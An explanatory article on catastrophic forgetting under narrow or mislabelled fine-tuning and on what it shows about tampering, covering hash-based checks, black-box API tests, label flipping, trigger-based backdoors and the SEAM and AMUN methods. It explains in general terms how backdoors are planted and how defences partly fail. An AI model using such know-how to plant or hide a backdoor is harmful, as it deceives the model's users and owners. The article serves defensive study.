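# Catastrophic forgetting after narrow or adversarial fine-tuning, and what it reveals about tampering

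## Trained classifiers, fine-tuning and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of earlier ability when a neural network is trained on new data. Researchers first demonstrated it in 1989, in small networks that learned addition facts, and it still affects image classifiers and language models. A network that recognises hundreds of kinds of object may stop recognising most of them after brief training on a few.

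Most research on catastrophic forgetting aims to teach a model something new without losing its earlier abilities. Forgetting also matters for security. Anyone who can alter a model can retrain it, and crude retraining noticeably reduces its accuracy on earlier tasks, so a sudden fall in accuracy may be a sign of outside interference. But legitimate retraining also lowers accuracy, and a careful attacker can leave accuracy almost unchanged. When does a loss of ability indicate tampering?

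### How a classifier works and learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photo, and returns a probability for each possible class. Its weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the input counts for or against each class. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the simple example of a four-pixel image that shows a cat, a chicken or a dog. For each class, the classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score. Suppose the scores are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. To turn them into probabilities, the classifier raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, here chicken.

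The toy classifier has twelve weights. The same design needs 7,840 weights to sort small clothing photos into ten classes. Modern networks stack many layers of such sums and have millions or billions of weights. A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next in a text.

During training, the loss measures how wrong the classifier is on a given example. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the example's label, whether or not that label is correct. If the toy image is labeled "chicken", the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it is labeled "dog", the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30.

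The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Each training step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the trainer sets. The gradient depends on the residual, which is 1 minus the probability the network currently gives the example's label. If the label is "chicken", the residual is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and the step raises the chicken score and lowers the other two. If the label is "dog", the residual is 0.90, so the step pushes the dog score up almost three times as strongly, and most of the downward push is on the chicken score. Labels that contradict a confident network therefore change its weights the most. Because every image passes through the same weights, a step made for one photo also changes the network's answers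 for others.

People judge the finished classifier by its accuracy, the share of a test set (examples kept out of training) that it gets right. *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Cho (2025), explains why training directly on accuracy fails. A tiny change to the weights almost never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays flat and can't be used to work out how to adjust the weights. This also means that tampering can change a classifier without changing its accuracy. If the probability of chicken fell from 0.69 to 0.45 and that of cat rose to 0.40, the classifier would have changed a good deal, but its accuracy on that image would be the same.

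### Fine-tuning and the measure of forgetting

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network on a new, usually smaller, dataset. The loss function and update rule can stay the same, but the old examples no longer contribute to the loss, so nothing in the training corrects the network if its answers to them get worse.

To measure forgetting, one tests the model on the old test set before fine-tuning, tests it again afterwards, and subtracts:

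forgetting = accuracy before − accuracy after

If a model answers 800 of 1,000 old test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 700 after, its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and forgetting is 10 percentage points.

Researchers calculate the subtraction in different ways. For a network that learns many tasks in a row, *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) defines the standard version as the network's best past accuracy on an old task minus its current accuracy. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of language models that learn new facts, averages the decline over five fixed benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and programming. It counts any improvement as zero, so a gain in mathematics cannot cancel a loss in programming.

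Within a single test, though, gains and losses still cancel. The model that fell from 800 correct answers to 700 may have lost 100 answers and gained none, or lost 250 and gained 150. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the answers question by question and counts gains and losses separately. It also corrects for guessing, because two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will show a quarter of the answers going from right to wrong, although neither model knew anything to forget. The question-by-question count is more useful for detecting a modification, since a model can lose many right answers and gain as many others while keeping the same total. It requires saved copies of the original model's individual answers, which a published accuracy figure does not include.

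### Four kinds of fine-tuning data

How much a network forgets, and in what pattern, depends on the new data. Four kinds are worth keeping apart.

Fine-tuning on correct examples of only a few classes can still severely damage a classifier. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, took image classifiers already trained on many classes and fine-tuned them on roughly half of those classes in a new visual style, such as sketches. In one case, accuracy on the classes in the new data rose by about 60 points, while accuracy on the absent classes fell from about 23% to about 3%. A likely reason is that no example is labelled with an absent class, so the residual pushes the scores of those classes down at every step.

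When Mai and colleagues restricted the network's choices to the absent classes, it still told them apart well. Its scores had shifted towards the classes in the new data, and adding one constant to the score of every absent class recovered much of the accuracy lost in the fall from 23% to 3%. This result was robust with plain gradient descent, but with the popular Adam optimiser, badly chosen settings did real damage. A drop in accuracy can therefore also overstate how much of the network has changed.

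If a classifier is fine-tuned on arbitrary images that are all labelled "chicken", it can reduce the loss without using the pixels, by raising the constant in the chicken score. Every training step pushes that constant up, and the first steps are large because the network gives "chicken" a low probability on most of the images. With enough training, the network answers "chicken" to every image, which would score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. A dataset of correctly labelled chicken photos also repeats a single label, but the residuals start small because the network already gives the right answer.

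Random wrong labels pull the network in many directions, since one cat photo may be labelled "dog" and the next "chicken". The training steps have only one thing in common: they lower the score of the true class. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.98, a correct label leaves a residual of 0.02, while a wrong one leaves a residual of at least 0.98, about fifty times larger. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this technique label flipping and notes that an attacker may have to corrupt a large percentage of the training data to degrade a whole model. The remaining correct examples counteract the wrong ones, but a dataset made up entirely of wrong labels has no correct examples to do this. A dataset of random wrong labels, or of a single repeated label, may be called blunt, because it pushes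 the network in a crude direction regardless of what the network knew.

A more careful attacker starts with a dataset that is mostly correct and covers the usual classes. The attacker then adds images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, and labels them all with one chosen class. The network learns to link the trigger with that class, which gives it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes it give the attacker's chosen wrong answer whenever an input carries the trigger. Because training still includes the ordinary examples, the model keeps its usual answers on clean inputs, so accuracy on those inputs is a weak test for backdoors.

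### Tampering and the weight file

NIST's glossary of security terms defines *tampering* as an "intentional but unauthorized" act that modifies a system, its parts, its intended behaviour or its data. For a trained network, this means a change to the weights that the owner or user did not authorise. If a hospital fine-tuned its own X-ray classifier on a narrow dataset, it would end up with the same model, and the same loss of accuracy, as if an intruder had secretly run the same fine-tuning. The model's behaviour can show that it has changed, but whether anyone authorised the change has to be checked in logs and records.

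NIST observes that attacks which degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy, because the damage is large. Backdoors are harder to notice because they affect only a small set of inputs, and a standard test set is unlikely to contain any of them.

Reading the weights does not reveal tampering either. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights", which an attacker can alter with serious effects on users. But anyone who has the weight file can do a much simpler check by computing the file's digest and comparing it with a trusted digest of the original. A digest is a short string that a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same digest, and altering a single weight gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with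 the same SHA-256 digest. Matching digests therefore show that the file has not changed, while different digests show that it has, but not whether the cause was an attack, an official update or a faulty download.

This is routine. During the training of *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a language model trained across many separate computers, each worker that generated training text downloaded the current weights in pieces, reassembled them, and compared their SHA-256 digest with one from the training machines. If the digests didn't match, the worker discarded its copy. An attacker who can replace a published model's file may also be able to replace the digest beside it, so publishers sign the digest with a secret key. For the models it hosts in its own catalogue, NVIDIA signs a list containing a hash for every file in a release. It uses the format that Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) present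 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* as a way to confirm that a model is authentic and untampered.

Comparing a file with the original shows whether it has changed, without any need to measure forgetting. Tests of behaviour matter when that comparison is impossible or does not answer the question.

Often there is no trusted hash for the file people run. Many users of open models download a quantised copy, in which a third party has stored the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The original developer's signature covers only the original file, and the copy has a different digest even if the third party made it honestly. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories of such copies and found that an outsider could not reproduce the exact files from the recorded information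 in any of them, because none recorded the software environment of the conversion. Such copies can be checked in principle, since Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories bit for bit after supplying the missing settings themselves. Until publishers record those settings, a matching signature on a quantised copy proves only who made it, and someone who had put a backdoor in the copy could also sign it validly.

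Companies offer many models only through an API, an interface that takes a request over the internet and returns the model's answer. Customers cannot hash the files of these models, so they must use black-box tests, which examine only the answers. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, checked 28 services on six platforms that sell access to language models and found seven whose answers were statistically inconsistent with the reference model. Different answers do not always mean different weights, because honest providers also change a model's output by adjusting the randomness of its word choice, penalising repetition or adding standing instructions, usually without documenting these changes (*API-TAIL*, 2026). A fair test has to allow for all of them before it counts a difference as evidence of different weights.

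Sometimes the owner already knows that the file has changed and needs to find out what the change did. A digest can't show this, because changing one harmless weight alters the digest as much as retraining that wipes out half the classes or plants a backdoor. To tell these cases apart, someone has to run the model on the old test set and on inputs that might trigger a hidden behaviour.

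## The 1989 addition networks and why new training overwrites old

Researchers also discovered catastrophic forgetting by testing a retrained network on its old material. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen wanted to know whether neural networks could serve as models of human memory. They taught a small network to add in roughly the order a child might learn, starting with sums containing a 1 and then moving to sums containing a 2. As the network learned the second set, it lost the ability to solve the first.

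### How fast the first sums disappeared

The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each unit had a numerical activation, which hidden and output units computed from a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. Three neighbouring active units in a row of twelve represented each digit, so 3 and 4 shared two active units. Four other input units indicated the operation, such as addition.

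McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target. This took about 35 passes through the set. They then switched to training on the 17 "twos" sums and kept testing the network on the ones. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) reports that it fell to 20% within five passes, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. Performance got worse in the first passes even on 1+2 and 2+1, which belonged to both sets.

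Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network and ran it five times, using two sets of 16 sums that did not overlap. The average number of ones sums it got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five, close to the original figures. But in ten further runs, the network still got an eighth of the ones sums right after forty passes, while the original got none. This may be because the scoring differed. Hetherington and Seidenberg took the possible answer closest to the network's output as its response, while French describes a stricter rule for the original, which required every output unit to be within 0.5 of its target.

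The network forgot sums with 1, such as 1+5, because it went on to train only on sums with 2, such as 2+5. Every label was correct, and the new sums did not contradict the old ones. The network was also large enough to learn both sets, since it learned all the sums when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them from the start.

People forget more slowly than these networks do. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it lost the first list abruptly.

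Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the problem was less serious than it looked. They took a network that had forgotten the ones and retrained it on a mixture of ones and unfamiliar "threes". Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. Over the first 25 passes, the network also made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, although the two sets were equally hard for a fresh network. So the weights had kept some information about the ones that the accuracy test did not detect, much as Mai and colleagues' image classifiers could still separate classes they no longer predicted. According to French's review, later experiments also found deeper forgetting, which relearning does not repair as quickly.

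Hetherington and Seidenberg blamed the forgetting on training in strictly separate blocks. When they gradually phased in new sets while phasing out old sets, the network still got 91% of the ones problems right 35 passes after it last trained on them.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist Models of Recognition Memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in a different task, the recognition test, in which a person studies a series of items and later says which items were in it. Ratcliff used networks that learn to reproduce their input as their output, and treated a close copy as recognition. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they studied new ones. Further learning could also make them worse at telling studied items from unstudied ones. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with earlier knowledge built in, but none solved either problem.

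French's review describes a mechanism that could produce the second problem. A network that has learned to copy enough different patterns may end up copying any input. It then "recognises" items it has never seen, because its errors no longer distinguish them from old ones.

### Overlapping representations

A network represents each input internally as a pattern of activations in its hidden layer. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that forgetting follows directly from overlap between the patterns for different inputs. French measured overlap by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

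Training on a new example changes each weight leading out of a hidden unit in proportion to that unit's activation, so it mostly alters the weights of the units the example activates. If an old example relies on the same units, its output changes too. Two examples that activated entirely separate hidden units could not interfere with each other through those weights.

To test the idea, French modified the training rule to slightly raise the activation of the most active hidden units and lower the rest, a technique called sharpening. A network with eight hidden units learned eleven associations and then one new one, and French counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. Ordinary training needed 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit per pattern cut this to 81, and sharpening two cut it to 53. With three, the average rose to 175, and with four, half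 the hidden layer, the benefit almost disappeared. In general, relearning took longer when the measured overlap was greater. The averages for the slow conditions are probably too low, since French stopped every run at 500 cycles. The experiment is also better evidence of how quickly a small network recovers than of how much it forgets, because the network usually got old associations badly wrong on the first test.

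In *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, Murre (1992) reached the same explanation through an analysis of Ratcliff's first simulations. The analysis traced nearly all the interference to hidden-layer overlap and found that two shared active units could be enough to erase a pattern almost completely. In Murre's own simulations, networks learned ten random patterns one after another and then reproduced the earlier ones less accurately than an untrained network would.

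This also explains why a larger hidden layer doesn't help. Murre notes that roughly half the hidden units are active for any input. If each unit is active at random half the time, two inputs share about one active unit in a layer of five and about five in a layer of twenty. Murre found slightly worse recall with twenty hidden units than with five, and Hetherington and Seidenberg found essentially no difference between 13, 25 and 50 units.

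Removing the overlap can make a network worse at generalising. A lookup table stores each fact separately, so adding a new fact leaves the old ones intact, but it can't produce an answer for an input it hasn't stored. A network can generalise to new inputs because similar inputs use the same weights, but this sharing also lets new training damage old answers. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off, because a system must change enough to learn but not so much that it loses what it learned before. French considered the conflict between generalising and resisting forgetting inevitable, and expected sharpening to make networks generalise less well, though this was still under study in 1991. Later methods that penalise changes to important weights face the same trade-off, because a network that cannot change much cannot learn much. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*,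 a 2024 review, finds that modern deep networks still "almost completely lack" the ability to learn continually.

Shared units are sometimes harmless. French's review describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which a network was first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, and later learning caused no catastrophic interference. New examples in such a domain resemble the old ones and have similar answers, so changes that fit the new examples also fit the old ones. Overlap therefore determines how strongly a new example affects an old one, but the effect can be helpful or harmful.

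### The gradient dot product

A short calculation captures both the strength of the effect and its direction. Let *g*new be the gradient of the loss on the new data, and *g*old the gradient of the loss on the old data, both at the current weights. A training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η × *g*new. The old gradient gives the rate at which the old loss rises with each weight, so multiplying each rate by the change in that weight and adding the results gives approximately

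change in old loss ≈ −η × (*g*old · *g*new)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. If the result is positive, the step that lowers the loss on the new data also lowers the loss on the old data. If it is zero, the step leaves the old loss unchanged to a first approximation. If it is negative, the gradients oppose each other and the old loss rises.

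Training on the new data computes only *g*new, so the update is the same whether the dot product is +5 or −5. The residuals of the old examples grow as the network gets them wrong, but they can't correct the weights because those examples are no longer in the training set.

When a network has learned its old data thoroughly, its old residuals are close to zero, so *g*old is too, and by the formula the first step should do little harm. But each step moves the weights away from the values that suited the old data, so *g*old grows and later steps can do much more damage than the first.

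This first-order formula treats the loss as a straight line near the current weights. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a closely related approximation on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each fact, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. They changed the weights slightly in eight directions, measured how the margins responded, and used the measurements to predict the effect of other small changes. In their main tests, the predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.974 or better. But five predictions of forgetting over a whole fine-tuning run failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any at which they had checked the approximation. The dot product explains why a step does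 harm, but it poorly predicts the result of a long run.

French's review describes a similar difficulty as "weight cliffs", places where a small change in the weights badly disrupts earlier learning. Its evidence is indirect, because the experiment it cites measured how long a tiny network takes to learn from slightly different starting weights.

### A classifier with one weight

A classifier with one weight *w* and one constant *b* can show the whole process. It takes a number *x*, computes the score *s* = *wx* + *b*, and answers B if the score is positive and A otherwise. The probability it gives to B is 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), a two-class version of the softmax calculation for cats, chickens and dogs. It starts with *w* = 3 and *b* = 0. The inputs +1 and +0.5 belong to B and −1 belongs to A, and the classifier gets all three right.

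Suppose someone now trains it only on *x* = +1, relabelled A, with a learning rate of 1. The classifier gives A a probability of 0.047 for this input, so the residual is 0.953. The first update subtracts 0.953 × *x* from *w* and 0.953 from *b*, which leaves *w* = 2.05 and *b* = −0.95. The residual is then 0.749, and the second update leaves *w* = 1.30 and *b* = −1.70.

| Input | Original class | Score at start | After one update | After two updates | Overlap with +1 |
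|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | B | 3 | 1.09 | −0.40 | 2 |
| +0.5 | B | 1.5 | 0.07 | −1.05 | 1.5 |
| −1 | A | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

After two updates, the classifier answers A to all three inputs, although nobody trained it on +0.5. By the original labels, it now gets one of the three right, down from all three. The boundary between the two answers has moved from 0 to 1.31, so the classifier answers A to every input below 1.31.

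The last column explains the pattern. An update at *x* with the label A changes the score at another input *x*′ by

−η × residual × (1 + *xx*′)

In the overlap 1 + *xx*′, the 1 comes from the constant *b*, which every input shares, and *xx*′ comes from the weight. For the input +0.5, the overlap is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the first update lowers its score by 0.953 × 1.5 = 1.43. For −1, the overlap is 1 − 1 = 0, so the changes to the weight and the constant cancel and the score stays the same.

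The score at +0.5 falls three-quarters as fast as the score at +1, but it starts only half as far above zero. With smaller steps, the classifier would therefore start to get +0.5 wrong as a side effect while it still answered B at +1, the answer that the training was meant to change.

The dot product of the old and new gradients also predicts that the old loss will rise. For +0.5 with its original label B, the old gradient is about (−0.09, −0.18) and the new gradient is (0.95, 0.95), so their dot product is −0.26. At a learning rate of 1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.26. The actual rise is 0.46, from 0.20 to 0.66, because the step is too large for a straight-line approximation. At a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.026 and the actual rise is 0.028. The residual at +0.5 grows from 0.18 to 0.48 and then to 0.74, so if that example were in the training data, its gradient would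 oppose the new updates more strongly at every step.

With the correct label B at +1, the first residual would be 0.047 instead of 0.953, so the update would be about 20 times smaller. The exact ratio is *e*³ because the starting score is 3. At a starting score of 5, a wrong label would move the weights about 148 times as far as a correct one. The correct label would also move the weights in the opposite direction, making the classifier slightly more confident about +0.5.

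### Many classes and one repeated label

The result carries over to a classifier with many classes, each with its own weights and constant. Suppose a step trains it on an image *x* with the label *c*, and let *p* stand for the probabilities it gives on that image. On any other image *x*′, the scores change as follows:

score of class *c*: + η × (1 − *p*c) × (1 + *x* · *x*′)

score of any other class *k*: − η × *p*k × (1 + *x* · *x*′)

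When the overlap term is positive, the step raises the label's score on the other image and lowers every other score. For the toy image of a cat, chicken or dog, a step on the label "dog" raises the dog score by 0.90 units and lowers the chicken score by 0.69 and the cat score by 0.21, where a unit is the learning rate times the overlap. If the image's overlap with itself is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, eight steps change the answer from chicken to dog. Any other image with the same scores and the same overlap with this one changes its answer at the same step.

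In the one-weight classifier, training on +1 did not push the input −1 towards the same label, because the product of the two inputs was negative. Pixel values that run from 0 to 1 never have negative products, so the overlap between any two images is at least 1, and every update pushes every image towards the label being trained. The same holds for the last layer of a deep network if the hidden activations it receives are never negative, as in many modern designs.

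These pushes partly cancel when the labels vary, because a step that raises the dog score on all images may follow one that lowered it, but they add up when a single label is repeated. The classifier's answer for an image changes to class *c* once the accumulated push exceeds the gap between the image's original top score and its score for *c*. If training continues until this has happened for every image, the classifier has collapsed to a single answer. Training a deep network also changes its hidden layers, which can speed up or slow down the collapse, so only experiments on such networks can show how many updates it takes.

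## Image classifiers retrained on wrong labels

A deep network can lose almost all its accuracy within about four updates. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) retrained an image classifier on 1,000 images, all wrongly labelled, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) fine-tuned another classifier for twenty passes on 5,000 images, also all wrongly labelled, and it stayed largely accurate. The results differ mainly because the labels in *Selective Amnesia* contradicted the answers the network was already giving, while the labels in *AMUN* agreed with them.

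### Collapse in four updates

Zhu and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes. Of these images, 2,500 carried a polygon-shaped trigger. The trained network had a clean accuracy of 92% and an attack success rate of 99%, meaning it assigned almost every image with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

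They then retrained this network on 1,000 clean images for a single pass in batches of 256, four updates in total. They did this ten times, giving wrong labels to 100 of the images in one run, 200 in another, and so on up to all 1,000. Clean accuracy and attack success both fell further as more labels were wrong, and both were close to zero when every label was wrong. Attack success fell slightly faster.

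Even a minority of wrong labels can dominate such an update, because their residuals are much larger than those of correct labels. If the network gives each image's true class a probability of 0.98 and a tenth of the labels are wrong, the mislabeled images account for more than four-fifths of the total residual.

The retrained network's accuracy was near zero, below the 10% it would get by guessing at random among ten classes. Zhu and colleagues had expected it to give every class a similar probability. It did worse because they picked each image's random label from the nine wrong classes, never the true one.

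Averaged over many random labels, a training step moves the score of each class in proportion to

how often the class appears as the label − the probability the network gives it

The push on the true class's score starts at 0 − 0.98, which is strongly downward. Each of the other nine classes appears as the label a ninth of the time and starts with a probability of about 0.002, so its score gets a push of about +0.11. The downward push continues until the true class's probability reaches zero. It would have stopped at 10% if the random labels had included the true class.

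If a ten-class network's answers had nothing to do with the true class, about a tenth of them would still be right by chance. Accuracy far below that shows that the network has kept a good deal of information about the classes, because it must still be able to recognise the right answer to avoid it so reliably. It also suggests that the cause was not training on one repeated label, which would leave accuracy at about 10%.

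### The formula for forgetting

Zhu and colleagues explain the collapse with a formula that they took from Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. It defines forgetting as the total squared change in the network's outputs on old inputs:

forgetting = sum over old inputs *x* of (output after − output before)²

This measures how much the answers move, whether they get better or worse. To predict the movement, the theory treats the network as a straight-line function of its weights:

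output after ≈ output before + φ(*x*) · (change in weights)

Here φ(*x*) is the list of rates at which the output for *x* changes with each weight. The overlap between two inputs, *K*(*x*, *x*′), is the dot product of their lists. It is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

Suppose the network trains on one new example, *x*new, until it fits the label as well as a small penalty λ on moving the weights allows. The output on an old input then changes by

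[*K*(*x*, *x*new) / (*K*(*x*new, *x*new) + λ)] × residual

Without a penalty, this gives the same three-quarters ratio between the scores at +0.5 and +1 as in the classifier with one weight.

For a whole dataset *X* of new examples, the formula becomes

change at *x* ≈ *K*(*x*, *X*) × [*K*(*X*, *X*) + λ*I*]⁻¹ × *r*

The first factor contains the old input's overlap with each new input, *r* contains the residuals, and *I* is the identity matrix. The middle factor corrects for overlap among the new examples, so that ten near-copies of a photo with the same label do not count ten times. If the network already predicts every new label perfectly, *r* is zero and nothing changes. The output for an old input also stays the same if that input has no overlap with the new ones, whatever their labels are.

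The labels enter the formula only through the residuals, *r*. Zhu and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed set of images, random wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible because they make the residuals as large as possible. Their proof shows only that an upper and a lower limit on forgetting both rise with the size of the residuals, so two equally wrong datasets could still do different amounts of damage. The proof also assumes that the matrix of overlaps between old and new inputs is symmetric and invertible, though in general it is neither. The argument doesn't depend on the wrong labels being random. Its multi-class version tracks only the class the network originally chose, so labelling every cat "dog" would produce the same residuals as giving cats random wrong labels.

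The straight-line step assumes that φ stays constant during training, which is reasonable only while the weights stay close to where they started. A network that goes from 92% accuracy to almost none has changed a great deal, and Su and Zhang's similar approximation failed on full fine-tuning runs. The formula also describes a network that has finished fitting the new labels, and it has no term for the learning rate or the number of steps, but the VGG-16 network had only four updates. Forgetting rose with the residuals, as the formula predicts, but the experiment does not test the formula's numerical predictions.

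### Restoring the main task without the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues used forgetting as a defence. Their method, SEAM (selective amnesia), is for someone who has a suspect model and some clean images but doesn't know the trigger. It first makes the network forget everything, then retrains it on the main task.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the forgetting step used about 50 images, equal to 0.1% of the original training set's size. The defender gave these images new random wrong labels on every pass and stopped when accuracy on them dropped below 20%, usually within ten passes. The recovery step then trained the network on about 5,000 other clean images with correct labels, for up to 100 passes or until accuracy returned to 97% of its original value.

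SEAM cut attack success from 99.95% to 1.17% on a VGG-16 network with a backdoor planted by the Reflection attack, which uses a faint reflection of another image as the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.62% to 90.99%. Across the 24 combinations of dataset, network design and attack that Zhu and colleagues tested, attack success ended at 3.67% or less, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.5 points. When they applied SEAM to four networks without a backdoor, accuracy fell by about one point on average.

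Someone checking for tampering who tested such a network only before and after the procedure would see a loss of a point or two and no sign that it had been close to useless in between.

The main task comes back quickly because the forgetting step leaves much of the network intact. Zhu and colleagues compared each layer of a VGG-16 network before and after that step and found the largest changes near the output. The early layers, which detect simpler features of an image, changed much less. The researchers also trained a ResNet-18, another standard image network, from scratch on a tenth of the usual number of CIFAR-10 images, and it reached only 71.79% accuracy. A network that had gone through SEAM reached 91.43% with the same amount of recovery data.

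On their account, the backdoor stays suppressed because the recovery images are clean. They overlap strongly with clean test images, so corrections made on one carry over to the other. The recovery images overlap much less with the features that respond to the trigger, so recovery does little to rebuild the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, since a photo with a small patch on it still shares most of its pixels with clean photos. But any correction that carries over to such a photo pushes the model's prediction towards the photo's true class, which also works against the backdoor.

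If overlap matters, a backdoor should survive better when images with the trigger produce nearly the same internal activity as clean ones. Zhu and colleagues tested an attack designed to create this similarity. After SEAM, it succeeded about 22% of the time, compared with 7% to 9% for another attack tested with the same amount of recovery data.

Recovery also depends on clean data. When 1% of the recovery images carried the trigger, SEAM's fidelity (the difference between clean accuracy and attack success, divided by the original accuracy) dropped from 98.2% to 65%. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) adapted SEAM to a network that separates malicious from harmless internet traffic. A recovery set equal to 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. With 5%, attack success fell from about 0.65 to 0.30,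 and even 10% did not eliminate it. Severi and colleagues note that this much verified data is expensive to obtain. The number of classes may also matter. With two classes, the only wrong label is the opposite one, so the forgetting step teaches the network to swap its answers, and swapping them back could restore the backdoor along with the main task.

Zhu and colleagues say that SEAM disables a backdoor without removing every trace. They fine-tuned treated networks on 10,000 images and found that attack success returned to at least 89% once more than 4% of the images carried the trigger. This is weak evidence that the old backdoor was still there, because 5% had been enough to plant the VGG-16 backdoor originally. A better test would also fine-tune a network that never had a backdoor on the same images. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*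 (2024) made this comparison for several other defences, and the cleaned networks quickly regained their backdoors, while the networks that never had one did not quickly acquire one.

### Labels that match the network's own mistakes

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also wanted a network to forget, but only particular training images. The goal of machine unlearning is to make a network behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples, for instance because a person has asked a company to delete their data. Networks are usually more confident about images they trained on than about new ones. The researchers therefore designed AMUN (adversarial machine unlearning) to lower the network's confidence on the chosen images to its level on new images, while keeping its accuracy.

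AMUN relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, often with a change too small for a person to notice. To make one, AMUN starts with a photo and a very small limit on how far its pixels may move. It follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to search for a change within the limit that alters the network's answer. If it finds none, it doubles the limit and tries again. Once it finds one, it labels the altered photo with the network's wrong answer, so a slightly altered cat photo that the network classifies as "dog" becomes a training example labeled "dog".

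Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues made adversarial examples from 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on only these examples for twenty passes. This training used a hundred times as many image presentations as the VGG-16 network's four updates. The ResNet-18 lost some accuracy on ordinary test images but remained, in their words, "noticeably accurate".

They then changed either the image or the label and repeated the training:

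| Image | Label | Does the label match the network's answer at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The network's mistaken answer | Yes |
| Adversarial example | A different wrong class | No |
| Original photo | The mistaken answer from the adversarial example | No |
| Original photo | A different wrong class | No |
| Original photo with random noise of the same size | The mistaken answer from the adversarial example | Probably not |

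Only the combination in the first row preserved accuracy well. Accuracy was considerably worse with all four substitutes, especially when the training data contained no correctly labelled images. The entry for random noise is marked "probably" because small random changes rarely fool a network, even when a carefully chosen change of the same size can.

These ablations (tests that change one ingredient at a time) are a fairer comparison than AMUN against SEAM, because the network, the original photos and the training settings stayed the same. They show that neither the adversarial images nor the adversarial labels protect accuracy on their own. Each adversarial image has to be paired with the label the network already gives it.

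The residual explains this, because it is much smaller when an adversarial example is labelled with the network's own answer than when a label contradicts that answer. On the boundary between two classes, the network gives each a probability of about 0.5, so the residual is also about 0.5, and it shrinks as the example moves further into the wrong class. Training on these examples makes the network more confident in an answer it was already giving.

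Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues add a second explanation, based on distance. An adversarial example is much closer to its original photo than any two training photos are to each other. If the training data also includes the original photo with its correct label, the network has to fit different labels to two almost identical images. It can do this by changing its decision boundary in that small region and becoming less confident about the original, which leaves its predictions elsewhere mostly unchanged.

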